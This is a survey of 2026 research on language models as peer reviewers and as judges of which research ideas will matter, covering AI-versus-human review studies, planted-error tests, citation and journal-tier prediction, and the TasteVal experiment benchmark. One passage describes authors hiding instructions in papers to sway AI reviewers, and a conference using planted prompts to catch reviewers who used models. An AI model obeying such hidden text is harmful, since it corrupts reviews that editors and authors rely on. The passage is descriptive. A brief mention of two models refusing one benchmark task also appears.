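In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review papers from *Nature* journals and from ICLR, a machine learning conference, then used GPT-4 to match its comments with those of the human reviewers. GPT-4 and a human reviewer had about as many points in common as two human reviewers did. Liang and colleagues also surveyed more than 300 researchers who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026),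 a review of the field, 57.4% found the comments helpful and 82.4% found them more beneficial than those of some human reviewers. Being more beneficial than some human reviewers is a low bar, since most researchers have received at least one poor review.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) reports a similar result with newer models on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, an AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms in a human review, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. Two good human reviewers evidently share few points, so matching their overlap is weak evidence that a review is good.

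Overlap is more useful for estimating what an extra reviewer would add. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and scientists judged 82% of those correct. One AI reviewer would therefore bring new points to a human panel, but each additional AI reviewer would add less. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. Some of this difference arises because the AI reviews listed only their most serious criticisms, which are the most likely to match.

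### Matching scores and decisions

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to review 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them. The AI recommendation matched the journal's decision on 27 of the 40 manuscripts (68%). Human reviewers reached a majority recommendation on 32 manuscripts, and it matched the decision on 23 of them (72%). The human reviewers had an advantage, because the editors read their reviews before deciding. The decisions are also a doubtful standard, since all the rejected manuscripts were eventually published in a journal.

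The AI reviews did worse in a much larger set of records. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed the 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which detection software had labelled as AI-generated. Among the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, but a higher average AI score only 71% of the time. These AI reviews came from reviewers who had a chatbot do their work, probably without choosing the model or prompt carefully. The committee may also have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

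AI reviewers also tend to give inflated scores. When Baumann and colleagues generated new reviews for 60 of the papers, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. A conference could correct for the inflation if the models ranked papers well, but their scores correlated with human scores at only 0.15. Noise in the human scores must explain some of the weak correlation, but the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.49, so the models were responding to something in the papers that affected human reviewers much less.

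### Grading the criticisms one by one

Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of the 82 papers. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its importance from 0 to 2, and if it was at least marginally important, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The AI models could read each paper's code and supplementary files and search the web, except for the publishers' sites.

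| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

All three models lead the best human reviewer in the last column, but only GPT-5.2's lead is statistically significant. All three also made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer did.

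Comparing percentages favors the models in one way, because Kim, Yoon and colleagues told them to list at most five criticisms, starting with the most important. The human reviewers made about nine on average and could include minor points. In total, 544 gradings of the best human reviewers' criticisms met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2 and 244 for the worst human reviewers. An author would therefore have received about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2. The limit of five lowered the model's total, so a longer AI review might narrow the gap.

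The grading was not blind, because the scientists' forms identified the AI reviews and only those reviews had a fixed format with supporting quotations. The scientists were less favourable to the models when they compared whole reviews than when they graded single criticisms. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for 49% of papers, and Claude's and Gemini's for about 30% each.

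Experts agree least on the importance of a criticism. When two scientists graded the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time and on importance 60% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.3 in both cases. The kappa for correctness is low partly because most criticisms were correct, so two graders would often agree by chance.

The scientists' most common complaint was that the models ignored the norms of a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that research groups at CERN keep such details internal, and nobody expects authors to publish them. An outsider might reasonably think this is a bad convention, so whether the model's criticism was a mistake depends partly on whether one accepts the field's standards.

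Other mistakes were more obvious. Claude Opus 4.5 said an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. The models were better than people at laborious checks. They read the submitted code and found places where it didn't match the text. One scientist admitted to rarely making this check because it takes so long.

### Blind comparisons

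*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) is the strongest blind comparison in favour of AI. It uses 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers, from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before journal submission. These reviews are unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which.

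The AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on which part of the review was compared. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs and also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. King and Worthington found that incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones. The 45 scientists found the opposite when they compared older models with the best human reviewers.

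In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li argues that AI judges share the AI reviewers' way of thinking, and that editors can't assess a review's scientific depth unless they read the paper as closely as its reviewers did. King and Worthington anticipated part of Li's first objection. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 was simply rewarding style, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts.

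Kim, Yoon and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about AI judges. They built one to grade new reviews by the same three standards. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had passed 60% of the criticisms in GPT-5.2's earlier reviews. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 75% and 53%. The AI judge therefore seems much more lenient than the scientists. Among its faults, Kim, Yoon and colleagues identify leniency towards technically detailed criticisms, which would probably favour AI reviews over human ones.

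Smaller comparisons with human judges have had mixed results. In the cardiology study, two editors scored reviews that the researchers had rewritten in a common format to hide their origin. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. But King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Li cites another study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

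### Trials at conferences

ICLR tested AI as an assistant to human reviewers in a randomised trial, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). A system commented privately on more than 20,000 reviews, and reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had changed found them more informative. The trial shows that a model can improve a vague review, which takes much less judgment than assessing the paper.

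AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI system write full reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in the main round of AAAI-26 received one review from the system, labelled as AI-generated, in addition to its human reviews. The system ran on a frontier model and cost less than $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the credits. It examined each paper in five stages, from the paper's argument to its significance, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code and search the web. It gave no score or recommendation.

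Authors and committee members rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2 in 5,834 survey responses. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 49% thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

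The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors may also have resented human reviewers for giving them low scores, which the AI never did. This might help explain why authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But even authors whose papers were accepted rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

ICML, a third machine learning conference, randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in scores or acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, so the trial understates any effect a ban would have if everyone followed it. Such violations also make it harder to measure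 a human baseline, because recent "human" reviews may be partly the work of a model.

### Finding planted errors

Planting errors in a paper gives a test with known answers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used models to insert 357 errors into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. Some were subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, and others were blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows the share of errors the AI reviewers found when given a one-sentence request for a review and when given a prompt of almost a thousand lines explaining what to check. Claude Code is an agent that used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers. Skepthical is Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which combines models from three companies.

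| | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Code | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |
| Skepthical (own instructions) | – | 71% | – | 77% |

The long prompt more than doubled Claude Code's score in both fields. In astrophysics, the agent wrote programs to check the papers' numbers when it had the long prompt, but with the short one it only read the paper and replied. Skepthical's advantage in astrophysics came largely from finding citation errors. It had to read the cited papers, and it found 47% of these errors, while no other system found more than 27%.

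A reviewer could find many errors by criticising everything, so Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on unaltered papers. For most systems, AI judges and automatic checks classed fewer than 10% of the criticisms as clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were clearly false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The results were similar in other fields. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. It made about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were valid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao et al., 2026) covered eight fields, and its best system, also built on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors. In both studies, pooling several models' findings caught many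 more errors than the best model alone.

Together, the systems that Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged the possibility of unreported measures. A careful reviewer would ask about them, because authors who test many measures and report only the successes can make a chance result look like a discovery.

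A model can also find an error and not report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) gave a system credit only if its written review listed the planted error as a weakness. The best system, built on a small open model, did this for 27% of 115 papers. Some of the errors missing from its reviews were in its working notes.

None of these tests gave human reviewers the same papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a planted flaw. People who review in their spare time are probably much worse than current models at this kind of checking. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that the task has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

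The newest models in any of these studies are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have no comparable scores. Newer models don't always do better at reviewing. Opus 4.8 found 52 of Litvak's errors, while the older Opus 4.6 found 59, though this gap could be due to chance.

### Writing papers to please an AI reviewer

Baumann and colleagues tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score without doing more research. They gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked it once to rewrite the paper, with no person checking the result. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average with AI reviewers. This may be partly because models can prefer text written by models, and King and Worthington cite other evidence of this preference. Human reviewers may also reward smoother writing, but this method takes no skill and doesn't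 break conference rules.

Other methods are plainly dishonest. Some authors have added hidden instructions to their papers telling an AI reviewer to be favourable. Baumann and colleagues also cite work in which small wording changes in particular parts of a paper raised its scores from AI reviewers. Most conferences forbid hidden instructions, but the organisers of ICML 2026 put them in the papers they sent to reviewers to enforce their own policy on AI use. This exposed several hundred reviewers who had given a paper to a model despite agreeing not to, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

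Defenders of AI reviewing reply that human reviewers have comparable faults. King and Worthington list bias for or against particular authors, superficial reading and missed major errors. In conference experiments, two committees often reached different decisions on the same paper. Defenders therefore argue that AI should be compared with the reviewers a journal can actually get. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, the worst human reviewers did no better than the models on any of the three standards.

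This is a good reason to add an AI review to a human panel, but a weaker reason to replace the panel. Different people tend to have different faults, so one reviewer may catch what another misses, while a single model will repeat its faults on every paper it reviews. Authors can also run a widely used model on their drafts before submitting and keep rewriting until its review is favorable, which they can't do with an anonymous human reviewer.

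## Predicting which papers and directions will matter

Several groups have tested research judgment against how papers were later received, for example how often they were cited. Models are now good at predicting which of two papers got many more citations, and a small fine-tuned model did better than journal editors at guessing the prestige of the journal that published an idea. It is much less clear that either skill amounts to recognising valuable research.

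### Forecasting citations

An early test of this kind, TastyBench, gave poor results. Mahajan and colleagues selected 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, all of which proposed new algorithms and had at least 20 citations. They ranked the papers by citation velocity, the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citations over its first 15 months. A model then saw descriptions of two papers' core ideas, without the results, and chose between them. Mahajan and colleagues used the Elo rating system from chess to turn many such choices into a ranking, and measured its correlation with the ranking by citation velocity.

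Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which paper had gathered citations faster, and longer summaries of the methods barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the models' taste is not superhuman. They hesitate to call it worse than people's, partly because they consider citation velocity a flawed measure.

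In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got far higher scores on a much larger set. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train open models to read both papers' titles and abstracts, reason, and pick the more cited paper. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a model had to be right with the papers shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

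Training raised Qwen3-30B's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, so the trained model leads by only 11 pairs. The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which are later than any in its training data, and 88.5% at picking which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores.

Differences between the two tests probably explain the gap. Tong and colleagues used only pairs with a clear difference in citations, while TastyBench asked models to rank papers on one narrow topic, with the least cited papers excluded. Abstracts also usually report how well the method worked, but TastyBench's descriptions did not.

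*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models more evidence. An AI agent worked offline with a collection of papers from three language-processing conferences between 2021 and 2024, including their authors and citation counts. Its tasks included predicting which of four papers from a 2025 conference would have the most citations by November 2025, and which of four levels a paper had reached, from the lowest level of acceptance to a best-paper award.

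Searching the collection improved accuracy by about ten percentage points on the citation questions but made little difference on the awards. The best agent on the awards, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 34% of 122 new papers right, compared with 29% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for guessing. Some of the low scores reflect poor use of tools. Gemini 3 Flash got none right, and when Gemini 3 Pro reviewed 1,759 runs across all the tasks, 29% had hit the message limit without finishing. The review also noted luck or guessing in 43% of the runs that reached the right answer.

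### Popularity and value

Tong and colleagues print one answer in which their trained model compares two papers published a week apart, one on a reinforcement learning algorithm and one on generating varied training data. The model correctly predicted that the algorithm paper would be cited more, partly on the grounds that algorithms would stay relevant longer than methods for producing data. That reasoning is sensible for predicting citations, but it would apply equally to a bad algorithm.

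Suppose that in 100 pairs like this one, the algorithm paper gets more citations 80 times, but researchers who try both ideas find the algorithm more useful only 50 times. A model that always picks the algorithm paper will score 80% on the citation test, even if its choices have nothing to do with usefulness. Suppose also that the algorithm paper gets more citations in 45 of the 50 pairs where it is more useful and in 35 of the 50 where it is less useful. A perfect judge of usefulness would then agree with the citations in only 60 pairs, the 45 where the algorithm paper is both more useful and more cited and the 15 where the other paper is. A famous author or laboratory can have the same effect as a popular topic, and the agents in *Proof of Time* could look up how often an author's earlier papers had been cited.

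Pairing two algorithm papers can detect this, because a preference for algorithms then no longer helps. Tong and colleagues ran similar checks on 245 pairs matched closely by topic, and on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. Training still improved their models' accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the models had learned more than which broad topics and well-known researchers attract citations.

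The models may still have learned what a popular abstract looks like. To show that a model recognises value, testers would need pairs in which the less cited idea is better by a measure that doesn't depend on citations. The experiments that compare two AI methods provide such a measure, but only for which method scores higher. Testing whether a model can tell which problems deserve attention would take years of follow-up, because researchers sometimes recognise a paper's importance late. Tong and colleagues define impact as a paper's total expected future citations, but they base their labels on its citations so far.

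The problem grows if a model learns to produce ideas that such a judge rates highly. Tong and colleagues had another model write several follow-up ideas for each of 4,000 papers. Their citation judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, the 30-billion-parameter version's ideas beat the untrained version's in 81.5% of comparisons, decided by a majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody carried out the ideas, and no panel of researchers rated them. As Si and colleagues found with ideas about prompting, even experts' enthusiasm for an untried idea is a poor predictor of how it will turn out.

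### Guessing the journal

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. They use journals' publication decisions instead. Their main test uses 120 pitches from management papers published after June 2025, each giving only the research question and the theory behind it. The judge places each pitch in one of four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", so guessing would score 25%. The correct answer is the tier of the journal that published the paper. The management specialists among the authors assigned the 19 journals to tiers.

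The human panel consisted of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches, or about three ratings per pitch. The majority vote excludes 31 pitches with tied expert votes. A second panel had 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

| Judge | Four tiers | Better of two pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
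| Experts, majority vote (89 pitches) | 41.6% | – |
| Junior researchers, majority vote (103 pitches) | 40.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| Experts, individual average | 36.2% | – |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | near 25% | 76.0% |

The fine-tuned models were trained on 4,479 earlier pitches labelled with their journals' tiers. Most models without this training sorted the pitches badly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in a single tier, and six of the 11 leading models never used the lowest tier. GPT-5.5, tested later, scored 27%. Extended reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, and a model trained to reason before answering scored 40%, well below direct fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-4.1 to predict which AI method works better.

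The last column of the table shows how often the models correctly identified which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time without fine-tuning and 84% with it. Even without fine-tuning, it could tell stronger pitches from weaker ones, but it could not locate the boundaries between tiers. The experts may have had the same difficulty, since their agreement on the exact tier was close to chance (a kappa of 0.05), but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better (0.31 on a measure that takes the order of the tiers into account). Gong and colleagues did not give the experts the two-way task, so much of the fine-tuned model's 18-point lead over them may come from its practice with the tiers.

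The experts also judged pitches that left out the data, methods and results, which journals consider along with the research question when deciding whether to accept a paper. An expert who called a pitch exceptional might have been right about the idea even though the study was too weak for a top journal.

Gong and colleagues argue that their fine-tuned models learned more than surface cues, because untuned models would otherwise have used those cues too. But an untuned model has no information about which topics or phrases go with which tier, and fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples can supply it. Other results suggest that much of what the models learned was specific to the field and the format. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell from 55% to an average of 38% on pitches from seven other social sciences, and Qwen3-4B fell from 59% to 32%. When Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches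 to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1 still scored 49%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 57.5% to 33%.

Models fine-tuned separately for each field did better, with top scores ranging from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 95% of the time on average across the eight fields. An editor could use such a model to sort submissions. But Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may inherit the journals' known bias towards incremental work and established schools of thought, and the editor could not detect that bias from the model's confidence.

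### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had each agent search it and write one proposal. They then compared over 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

They measured the match between ideas in three steps:

- A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan.
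- For each 2026 paper, another model checked whether any of the five most similar proposals agreed with it under each heading.
- Rarer matches counted for more. If a share p of the 2026 papers matched another 2026 paper under a heading, that heading had a weight of −log₂ p. A heading on which half the papers match has a weight of 1, and one on which 1 in 32 match has a weight of 5.

The 2026 papers matched one another at 11% to 14% on this scale, and Zhong and colleagues call this the human level. The proposals reached 18% of that level on average, and 26% on a similar measure of which earlier papers they cited. The comparison favours the researchers, who could read each other's work during 2026. The papers also far outnumbered the 300 proposals in each batch, but batches up to 17 times larger closed little of the gap.

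The agents agreed with researchers about problems much more often than about solutions. For example, some large models are divided into parts called experts, and loading the required experts into memory takes time. A 2026 paper retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would reuse those already loaded. One agent's proposal left the model unchanged and predicted the required experts from the prompt's topic. The proposal counts as a miss on the solution, but nobody has compared the two solutions.

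A high match rate is not a sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but human reviewers rated its proposals by far the lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest ratings. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match than specific ones. The other models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but a stronger model would not necessarily match more.

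Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The largest gap was in expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. But the reviewers read abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. They also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores.

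Zhong and colleagues think few of the unmatched proposals are good directions that everyone else missed, because reviewers scored them lower on expected success than the matched ones (47 compared with 54). With only 48 proposals in each group, that difference could be due to chance, and the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same.

### When a model disagrees with the authors

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoided citations and journal decisions because earlier research suggests that these reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. They gave models the goal and results of a recent machine learning paper and two directions for future work, one suggested in that paper and one from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 such pairs in both orders.

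When shown each pair in both orders, the eight models picked the authors' direction both times in 45% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 67.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases. They picked the other direction both times in 15% to 36%, and changed their answer with the order in the rest. Ten people, most with a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience in machine learning, saw 23 of the pairs in one order only and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. If scored on one order, the models would average about 64% on the full set, so these results show no sign of a large difference between the models and these people.

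Agreement with the authors would be weak evidence of good judgment. A program that chose the direction whose text was more similar to the project description would agree with them on 80% of the pairs, more than any of the models did.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since the alternative was another team's real suggestion and could be the better one. One project was an AI assistant for scientists that passed each task to the right specialised agent 90% of the time. The authors wanted to build more flexible software for coordinating the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended making the agents more reliable on long tasks, because a 90% success rate per step leaves only about a 35% chance of completing ten steps. When prompted to predict the authors' choice instead, it correctly picked their direction.

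Such switches were uncommon. Trehan and Chopra asked seven of the models to predict the authors' choice on the pairs where the models had consistently disagreed with it. The models kept their original answer 73% of the time and switched consistently to the authors' direction only 7% of the time. Most disagreements may therefore partly reflect a failure to predict what the authors would want. The models also often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs, and at least four models preferred the alternative on 24 of the 80. This overlap may reflect a merit the authors overlooked or a shared bias, such as a preference for work that tests a method at larger scale. To find out which, someone would have to pursue both directions and compare the results.

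## Choosing and interpreting AI experiments: TasteVal

When a model and an expert disagree about which experiment to run, running both is the surest way to find out who is right. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had 20 models and 24 experts direct experiments on the same AI research problems and scored each participant by the results. Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert to reach the same result. But every problem came with a quick and accurate measure of progress. Two models also worked without that measure, and they seemed to do much worse.

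### How the test works

Each participant, human or model, decides what to try but never writes or runs the code. The participant describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports the results without interpreting them. All participants use the same coding agent, which is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. An AI monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself. A second monitor sends back reports that contain advice.

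Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the eight tasks from scratch and keep them secret to prevent contamination. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. They published one task that they left out of the test. In it, the participant chooses the best 500 million tokens for training a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The score is the trained model's prediction error averaged equally across the languages, although the pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The participant has to decide how strictly to filter out spam and how often to repeat the Zulu text. Jaffe and Sherburn's example of a sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share with no filtering. This repeats the Zulu text four or five times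 and gives a baseline for judging later changes.

Participants get 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU, a chip used to train AI models, and must finish within 120 hours. They can run only one experiment at a time, and time spent thinking while the GPU is idle does not count towards the 40 hours. When an experiment produces a solution, they see the solution's score on a validation set, data reserved for checking progress. Their final result is the score on a separate test set, which they never see.

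### The compute multiplier

*TastyBench* had already described research taste as a multiplier on computing power, because someone who picks the right experiments learns more from the same number of GPU hours. Jaffe and Sherburn made this into a measurement:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert reaches a score in 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

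Two runs rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count the weaker run as taking all 40 hours and the stronger run as taking only the hours it needed to reach that score. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Each model attempted each task six times, and its overall multiplier is a geometric mean, in which results of 2 and ½ cancel out.

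This comparison becomes uninformative for models far from the experts' level. A very weak model may never match the expert's first attempt, and for a very strong one the formula measures only how soon it passed the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. They base the conversion on models that fall within range of both reference points. The multiplier for Opus 5.5 depends on this conversion, whose ratios varied up to ninefold between tasks.

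The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
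| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table with an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the tasks, but scoring all the models on the other seven barely changed their multipliers. An AI auditor found no rule-breaking in the submissions that counted for the four leading models, so cheating does not explain the lead.

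Jaffe and Sherburn published their results in October 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and they tested no Gemini models.

### Why the multiplier grew faster than the final scores

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in that rate. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose by about 60%.

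Both trends can be right, because progress on a research problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert's score is 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes on 0.8 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25, since the expert reached that score in 10 hours. If the next two models finish on 0.9 and 1.0, their multipliers are 0.5 and 1. The multiplier has doubled twice while the final score has risen by a quarter. A small improvement in the score raises the multiplier more when the expert's curve is flatter.

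The multiplier is the more useful number for a laboratory that is short of GPU time and wants to know how much of it a model would save. Measured from the naive solution, Opus 5.5's solutions were on average 14% better than the best expert's, not 2.3 times as good, as its multiplier of 2.3 might suggest.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks tends to shift all the models together. The three-month doubling also held up when they changed the reference points or dropped the two newest models, but it describes less than a year of progress on eight tasks. When they resampled the tasks and runs to check when the pace changed, the change fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples, and usually on a nearby release in the rest.

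### How strong were the experts?

The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. They then worked for a median of 67 hours. This makes them a far more serious baseline than Wen and colleagues' experts, who spent nine minutes on each pair of AI methods predicting which would work better.

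At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The models' multipliers are averages over six attempts. This comparison favours the experts, so a model that equals the baseline is probably better than a typical expert from this group.

Comparing single runs also favours people, because an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly for the expert's time, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best solution. But that would use 32 times as many GPU hours, so it would not help a laboratory whose GPUs are already busy.

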